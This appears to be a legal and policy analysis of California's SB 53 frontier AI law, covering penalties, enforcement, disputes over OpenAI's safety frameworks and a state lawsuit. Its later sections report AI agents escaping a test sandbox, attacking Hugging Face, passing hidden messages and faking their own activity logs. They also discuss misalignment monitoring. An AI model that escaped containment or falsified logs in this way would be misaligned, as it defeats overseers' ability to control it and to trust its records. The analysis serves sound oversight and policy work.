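A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and security against model theft. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them, but a company that breaks a commitment in its framework violates state law.

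Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may be dangerous but legal. California's frontier AI law partly closes this gap. If a large developer's framework promises a test before every release and the company skips it, the attorney general can now seek a penalty even if nobody was hurt.

The weakness is that precise promises are riskier for a company than vague ones, as lawyers who review a framework before publication will notice. A company can easily breach a promise to run a named test before each release, but it can hardly ever breach a promise to "consider appropriate testing."

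*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could lawfully publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework with a justification. Even if a company finds that a model already on the market poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 doesn't itself require the company to reduce that risk.

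SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish changes to their frameworks, which makes breaches harder to prove. Suppose a company releases a model without a promised test. When the attorney general asks why, the company produces a revised framework, dated a week before the release, that no longer requires the test. On one reading of the law, the company has complied if it publishes the revision within 30 days. An outsider who compared the release with the framework then on the website would have seen an apparent violation, even though there may have been none.

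Companies have reasons not to remove commitments from their frameworks. Customers and journalists can compare the frameworks, and a company would be embarrassed to explain officially why it dropped a safety test. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that without it, competition would give developers growing reasons to cut back their voluntary safety and disclosure programmes. SB 53 makes such cuts more visible but doesn't prevent them.

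### The million-dollar cap

A large developer can be penalized if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a statement the law forbids, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it sets no civil penalty for those that don't. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars and trained an extremely powerful model could count as a smaller developer if its revenue is still low.

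Some secondary accounts mention a $10 million penalty tier that isn't in the enacted text. It comes from an earlier draft, in which penalties rose in steps with the seriousness of the violation. The Assembly privacy committee's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, records that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. It also mentions a $10 million penalty in New York's bill as it then stood, which may have added to the confusion. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), a copy of the codified section, lists no amendment since SB 53 created it.

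#### What counts as one violation

SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. A company that publishes a transparency report 100 days late owes at most $1 million if that is one violation and up to $100 million if each day is a separate one. The first reading seems much more likely, because EPCRA and Proposition 65 both state that penalties accrue daily and SB 53 doesn't.

False reports give the attorney general more to work with. Take a company whose framework promises a test for help with biological weapons. It skips the test and then claims in its transparency report that the model passed. The attorney general could allege four violations:

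1. The company broke its framework by skipping the test.
2. It made a false statement about following the framework.
3. It made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.
4. Its transparency report wasn't a "compliant document".

That would allow up to $4 million in penalties. A court might well treat the last three as a single lie, but skipping the test and lying about it are different acts, probably on different days, so a maximum of $2 million seems fairly secure. The maximum could rise again if the company repeated the claim in a blog post and in testimony to legislators.

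California courts have sometimes counted violations very broadly under other laws. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The rate was only $1,250 per violation, but the court counted individual marketing communications, which brought the total to roughly 240,000 violations. The case shows that a cap on the penalty for each violation doesn't limit the total penalty, although a judge is unlikely to count the same way when each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, not least because the constitution forbids excessive fines.

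This way of counting also partly avoids a flaw in the EPA's penalty grid, which can charge a company less for reporting false numbers than for reporting none. SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty for a missing report and a false one, but a court can treat the false report as more severe, and the company that filed it has probably committed more violations.

#### Small next to the companies

$1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 17.5 hours of sales, for the smallest company that counts as large, and about 26 minutes of sales for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

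The late amendments reduced the maximum penalty relative to revenue by more than the cut in the cap suggests, because they also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. For a company at the threshold, the top penalty fell from 10% of revenue in the earlier draft to 0.2% in the final version.

Suppose the company with $20 billion in annual revenue is about to release a model that will bring in a tenth of its sales. Delaying the release by a week to finish the promised test would cost about $38 million if the company never recovered those sales. Even if it were certain to pay the full $4 million for skipping the test and lying about it, the penalty alone wouldn't make it wait. It would need another reason, such as a court order or the damage to its reputation.

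SB 53 doesn't mention injunctions, but it leaves existing remedies in place. The attorney general can therefore probably get an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. Private plaintiffs who have lost money might also be able to sue under that law for an injunction or restitution, since SB 53 reserves only the penalty for the attorney general.

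### How the attorney general could find a false claim

SB 53 includes no audit right or inspection programme. ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions, and fears that only fairly egregious cases will come to light.

California law lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, issue investigative subpoenas before filing a case. If the attorney general suspects a violation, a subpoena for test logs could show within days whether a test took place. But someone has to know which logs to ask for, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep them, whereas EPCRA requires factories to keep the records behind their forms. The nearest equivalent in SB 53 is a duty to keep the unredacted version of any published document for five years.

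The Office of Emergency Services receives more information than the public does. It must review every incident report that a developer files, and may review reports from members of the public. Its job is mostly to receive and summarise reports, and SB 53 doesn't give it power to check them against a company's records. It can pass incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government. From January 2027 it must also produce an annual report that anonymises and combines the details of incidents, so the report might not show whether a particular company reported one.

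The state didn't plan for a large enforcement staff. An analysis for the full Assembly, also titled *SB 53*, estimated that the Department of Justice would need at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hired people to bring cases. That would pay for perhaps one or two lawyers. The Office of Emergency Services was expected to need up to a few million dollars a year, mostly to handle reports.

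### Why the law has no audits or public right to sue

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53 by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The committee's *SB 53* analysis describes both bills, and the differences between them explain much of what SB 53 leaves out.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Safety measures | Set by law, including the ability to shut a model down | Chosen by the developer |
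| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Unredacted safety records | Attorney general could demand them | No special power to demand them |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, then 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Court orders and damages | Attorney general could seek both | Not mentioned |

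SB 1047's percentage penalties would have applied when a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first offence would have started at around $10 million and risen with the cost of training.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of those models. But he also called for "severe consequences for bad actors" that were clear and enforceable. A penalty worth less than a day's revenue does not seem to meet that description.

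He then commissioned a report from an expert group (Bommasani and colleagues), and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations. At a committee hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener called SB 53 "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill".

Even this milder bill lost several enforcement provisions shortly before it passed. The late amendments removed the annual independent audits that would have begun in 2030, although the expert group had emphasised independent evaluation. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and added the good-faith exception to the ban on false statements. The committee's analysis attributes the changes to opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

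The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error and might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation without penalty.

The legislature didn't grant that last request, a right to correct violations, which would have let AI companies release a model without its safety report and publish only when challenged, much as the Steel Company did with its overdue forms. Under SB 53 as enacted, the violation stands even if the company publishes the next day. The $1 million penalty is only a maximum and the amount has to reflect severity, which weakens the complaint about paperwork errors.

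### The case for "trust but verify"

The best defence of this design is that nobody yet knows which safety measures work. In *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that rules adopted too early could entrench bad policies, while waiting could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence that later rules will need. Companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the disclosures.

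*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

This is a good argument against writing test procedures into a statute, but a much weaker one against audits. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it described, and the state would not have to decide which tests are best. If SB 53 is meant to generate evidence, the state also has a strong interest in knowing whether that evidence is true.

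SB 53 as enacted relies mostly on trust in developers and provides for little verification. Singer and colleagues partly accept this, writing that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government is told enough about serious incidents. They also say that SB 53 shouldn't be the last word on governing advanced AI. Bommasani and colleagues were blunter the year before, warning that transparency alone is insufficient and that independent verification is necessary. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

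Some of the Carnegie report's contributors have a stake in how SB 53 turns out, so they are not neutral judges of it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the state's expert group, now works at Anthropic, and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services. These roles also give them useful knowledge of the law.

### Changes since August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, after two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company wanted the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI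 also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

OpenAI's August 21 proposal would require disclosure of some incidents that injured no one, but it wouldn't raise the penalty or require anyone to check whether a company had reported everything. OpenAI made the proposal ten days before the legislative session ended, and it doesn't appear to have passed.

Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on September 9. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI models. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer may pay its own assessor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

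SB 813 explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. Developers have a modest incentive to take part, because if someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider that an audit took place. But the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. SB 813 could still be useful if legislators later make audits compulsory, since approved auditors would already exist.

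WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found only one new private right of action in the session's AI and privacy bills, for children harmed by companion chatbots. The other bills leave enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general.

More changes may follow in 2027. At an Assembly hearing on SB 53 on October 27, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draft safety recommendations, but he leaves office in January. Leathley also reports that Anthropic wrote to Newsom in October to say that courts should be able to block AI systems that pose severe risks. That power would affect a company's decisions far more than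 a $1 million penalty, because it could stop the product from earning money.

### xAI's suit against the training-data law

SB 53's penalties are useful only if the courts let California require the disclosures. In *xAI v. Bonta*, filed in December 2025, xAI argued that AB 2013, the state's training-data disclosure law, takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow.

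In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 during xAI's lawsuit because the company hadn't shown that it was likely to win, partly since it had described its supposed trade secrets only in general terms. The ruling kept the law enforceable, but it was preliminary and didn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

The trade secret argument would be weaker against SB 53 because, unlike AB 2013, it lets developers redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions.

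A free speech challenge is a more serious threat to the law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with another of Musk's companies against a California law that made social media platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the social media law probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could make the same argument about having to explain what it considers a catastrophic capability.

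California would have some good replies. SB 53 concerns the safety of a company's own products rather than political speech, and it lets developers choose their own thresholds. Its purely factual duties, such as reporting an incident, look fairly safe. The duty to publish a framework is more vulnerable because it requires a company to give its judgment about disputed risks. If a court struck down that duty, the attorney general could lose the power to penalise companies for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. The ban on misleading statements would probably survive, because SB 53 keeps its other provisions in force if one is invalid.

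### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could end enforcement of SB 53 by passing a law that overrides it. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, SB 53 became "a top target in Washington" almost as soon as Newsom signed it.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome. According to WilmerHale, the heads of leading AI companies met Trump at the end of September and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

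SB 53 nevertheless remains in force. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so without a new federal statute the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that SB 53 conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. The department could argue that California is regulating business in other states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost.

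Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard violates SB 53. The standard can be a guidance document, so California could penalize developers for breaching federal guidance that has no penalties of its own.

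Much therefore depends on any federal law that replaces SB 53. OpenAI favours "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. ARI worries that Congress will copy SB 53 as it is. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix a definition or raise a penalty fairly quickly, but federal laws can take years to amend even when most people agree on the change. A national version with a $1 million cap and no audits could therefore last a long time.

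## The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by ignoring its own safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of SB 53. The Midas Project could make most of its case from documents that OpenAI had published, without a subpoena or a source inside the company.

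### The clause and the rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model counts as High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. For each threshold, a table gives the risk in one column and the safeguards in the next.

The dispute is about safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developer's intentions. A model that is good at hacking could escape OpenAI's controls or sabotage its research even if no customer misused it. The clause therefore applies when OpenAI uses such a model on a large scale inside the company.

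| Where | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards column | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment |
| Framework, risk column | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks |
| System card, introduction | GPT-5.3-Codex is the first model OpenAI treats as High for cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards" |
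| System card, note on internal deployment | The framework's wording is "ambiguous", and these safeguards are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no evidence that the model had this ability.

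If the safeguards column is read on its own, the High rating is enough to trigger the duty. OpenAI's reading adds a condition from the neighbouring column, which explains why such models are dangerous. An appendix to the framework makes that reading harder to defend. It lists lack of autonomy as one of several claims OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment, and suggests supporting the claim with tests. Listing it would have little point if the duty never applied to models without autonomy.

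OpenAI has some textual arguments too. It calls the appendix illustrative, and the heading of the safeguards column calls the entries "guidelines". The framework also requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High in any category, but it lists this requirement as a potential response to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that it covers only models with that ability.

At least one outsider had read the clause the way the Midas Project does long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, said that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project's reading seems clearly better, but the "probably" suggests the wording wasn't perfectly clear even to a careful reader with no stake in the dispute.

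### Who has to prove autonomy

OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", which are tests of related abilities, and that its own experts agreed. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

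The disagreement is largely about who has to prove how autonomous the model is. If lack of autonomy is a way to satisfy the duty, OpenAI has to demonstrate it, but if the duty applies only to autonomous models, someone else has to show that this model is one. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, so the choice between these readings could decide the case.

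OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but applied the rating anyway because it couldn't rule this out. If it had taken the same approach to autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading.

The public evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation* lists long-horizon planning among the model's weaknesses.

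Companies also have a strong incentive to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about the Midas Project's work, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, on the pressure the policy created "to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

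### What the documents can't show

The Midas Project found a tension between two published documents. To prove a violation, the attorney general would also need to know what OpenAI was doing internally.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it monitored all internal use of Codex through its standard tools, so employees were clearly using these models, but it didn't say how much. The monitoring reviewed the model's actions only after they had happened. OpenAI justifies its safeguards in internal documents called Safeguards Reports, and it conceded that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a report on the risks of internal use.

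That concession is damaging, but it concerns only one kind of safeguard. The framework also lets OpenAI rely on other claims, such as that the model follows instructions reliably or that its permissions and internet access are restricted. Outsiders can't tell which restrictions were in place on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI's argument that the safeguards weren't required suggests that it hadn't fully implemented them, though a cautious lawyer might make that argument even if it had.

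An investigative subpoena could settle much of this. In the framework, OpenAI promised to keep records of the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews releases, and of the group's decisions and reasoning. Internal messages might also show how staff understood the clause before February. OpenAI's explanation would look honest if they had always thought autonomy was a condition. But if they had been planning to install the safeguards until the launch date got close, the company's statement about the "intended meaning" might be misleading too.

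#### Vague wording as a defence

Even complete records might not settle what the clause requires. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a judge could treat a safety framework the same way. But courts also tend to resolve doubts in the defendant's favour when a law imposes a penalty. It isn't clear which approach a California judge would take to a promise that a company wrote and a statute made binding.

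SB 53's good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements, so it wouldn't directly excuse a breach of the framework. Ambiguity could still help OpenAI persuade a judge that there was no breach, or that any breach was minor and deserved a small penalty.

In the meantime, OpenAI decides whether a model is covered. If that is unclear, the framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final say, and OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can overrule them. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a release.

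### What happened after the complaint

The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex. It sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, but the caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

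OpenAI promised in the system card to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. It apparently hadn't done so by September. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of twelve AI companies' safety frameworks and found no labeled version of OpenAI's after April 2025.

OpenAI presented its note as an explanation of what the clause had always meant, so in its view it had made no change that SB 53 required it to publish within 30 days. If a court accepted that, a company could use a model's system card to narrow a promise that applied to that same model.

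OpenAI has changed its practice more than its wording. In a later statement about GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, OpenAI said that it monitors every use of the model as an agent for misalignment, including during training and evaluation. It said the monitors can trigger a response to interrupt risky activity. OpenAI also acknowledged that a misaligned model with advanced hacking skills poses a danger during internal development as well as after release.

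#### A new framework and a new complaint

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits the company to assess each new model for four risks and assign each risk a tier from one to three. The risks are cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

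The Midas Project compared this promise with the system cards and alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 again. The cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the new document as explaining how its practices match regulatory requirements.

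This complaint looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends less on what a clause means. The system cards don't prove that OpenAI failed to assign tiers, since it may have assigned them privately. But if OpenAI never assessed loss of control, it seems to have broken its framework. If it did assess loss of control, SB 53 probably required it to publish a summary of the results. OpenAI would have to show that its existing assessments covered loss of control or that it had published the summary elsewhere.

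### Similar disputes at Google and xAI

Gallagher describes two cases in which outsiders could check a company's promise against a number. In one, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, but the case shows that a company can dispute which models a limit covers even when the limit is precise.

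Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. Given the scores, outsiders had good reason to ask for those evaluations, but they couldn't check what Google had run.

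### How companies change their promises

An outsider checking a release against a framework needs the text that was in force on the release date. Zhu's study examines how easily readers can follow changes to the frameworks, not whether companies obeyed them or covered everything SB 53 requires. The earlier *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies against 65 criteria, mostly scoring their frameworks as they stood at one time.

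Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. For each change to what a company had to do, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn of it.

- In the eight revisions that came with an account, companies didn't clearly identify 252 of 392 changes (64%). For 118 of these (30% of the total), they didn't even mention the general type of commitment that had changed.
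- Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document.
- Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, against 52% of those that strengthened one.

OpenAI's 2025 revision, for example, dropped an earlier version's commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" and kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluations. OpenAI did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its list of changes.

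The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu used AI models for the initial coding and the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. The codes matched much more often on whether the company had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is probably more reliable than the 64%.

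SB 53's duty to justify changes doesn't seem to have made them easier to follow. Companies didn't clearly identify 60% of the changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards, although eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect. A company can satisfy the duty by explaining in general terms why it revised its framework, without listing which promises it dropped.

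Sometimes the old text isn't available for comparison. Zhu found nine cases in which companies replaced a file with a changed one under the same web address or version label, and in two of them the changes were material. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check it against the original texts. The attorney general could probably demand the old versions, but a group like the Midas Project would need to have saved its own copies.

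Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes copies showing every edit for most revisions of its main safety policy, but not for the largest, which loosened several commitments.

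## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its newest models could hack, after switching off the safeguards that normally stop them. The test was meant to have no connection to the internet, but AI agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently looking for information about the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and they accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test. The public learned of the attack from Hugging Face on July 16, and of OpenAI's part in it on July 21.

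The Midas Project could only compare OpenAI's documents with one another, but Hugging Face had its own records of what the agents did. OpenAI could therefore hardly have kept the attack secret, and SB 53 played no part in revealing it.

### Why SB 53 didn't require a report

The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

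The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event:

| What SB 53 covers | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury" | No. Nobody is known to have been hurt |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No. The harm was far too small |
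| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No. OpenAI lost control, but without any known injury |
| A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Debatable |

The second entry doesn't apply because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk so narrowly. The definition covers cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, but nothing suggests that the damage to Hugging Face came anywhere near the $1 billion threshold.

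The third entry is probably the most surprising, because losing control of a model isn't reportable in itself. If the agents had broken into a hospital's computers and left before anyone was hurt, that entry still wouldn't have applied.

SB 53's 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents applies only to events that meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident, so it doesn't cover near misses outside that definition.

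#### The exclusion for evaluations

Only the fourth entry doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* omits that entry and describes the duty as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

The exclusion for evaluations applies only to this entry. Under the third entry, a developer would still have to report a model that injured someone during a test. The exclusion is sensible because safety researchers often try to provoke a model into deceiving them under controlled conditions. If developers had to tell the state each time this succeeded, the office would receive many reports of tests that had gone as planned, and developers would have a reason to run fewer tests.

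SB 53 may not exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, though KQED reports that it expressly does. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. According to Mission Local, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI presumably hadn't set out to test for that. OpenAI could reply that a test of advanced hacking is bound to elicit attempts to get around controls, including those on the test itself.

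Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 doesn't specify how large an increase is material. Agents that can break into a company without human help seem closer to causing a billion-dollar cyberattack than any previously seen outside a laboratory. But these agents seem to have been trying to do well on a test, and they did limited damage.

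I don't think Snow's conclusion was unreasonable, but it looks less certain for the fourth entry than for the other three. He testified 16 days before OpenAI published its main report on the attack, so his office may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Senator Scott Wiener believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no injury resulted. An incident could have qualified, for example, because a model acted autonomously without a user's request or because important controls failed.

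The state depends on developers to judge whether an incident meets the definition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### From a warning letter to a lawsuit

State attorneys general didn't need SB 53 to start asking questions, because they also enforce general consumer protection laws. On August 3, fifteen of them, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent on behalf of the group, made three main demands:

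- OpenAI should preserve its records of the attack, of earlier incidents and of any staff concerns about testing.
- It should make sure that nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing or for reporting harmful conduct.
- It should stop prompting models to pursue advanced attacks in internal tests until it could show that it was able to do so safely.

A letter like this isn't an order, so OpenAI could lawfully have refused the third demand. The first demand had more force because, as the attorneys general pointed out, a company that destroys evidence after receiving such a letter risks sanctions if someone later sues.

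Alabama went further on August 20 and sent OpenAI a subpoena, with answers due on September 14.

California wasn't among the fifteen states. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, announced a formal investigation in September. His office served an investigative subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena sought more information about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

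Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, which was 47 days after he served the subpoena and less than four months after OpenAI admitted its role. EPA took more than three years to file a complaint against Woodcrest, the toymaker that had already handed over its missing forms. Bonta's case is much harder to prove, but he had far more reason to hurry because the attack had made national news.

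### What California alleges

The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business itself. Bonta brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He has yet to prove any of his allegations in court.

#### Misleading the public

For a fraud claim under the Unfair Competition Law, the state normally has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. Unlike a private plaintiff, it doesn't need to show that anyone relied on the statement and lost money.

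In the complaint, the California Attorney General contrasts what OpenAI told people about its testing with what allegedly happened:

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources |
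| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections while training and experimenting with models |
| It used secure environments that models couldn't break out of | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack |

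The allegation about removing protections is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards for this test, because it couldn't measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do it. Whether OpenAI's public statements made this clear is a separate question.

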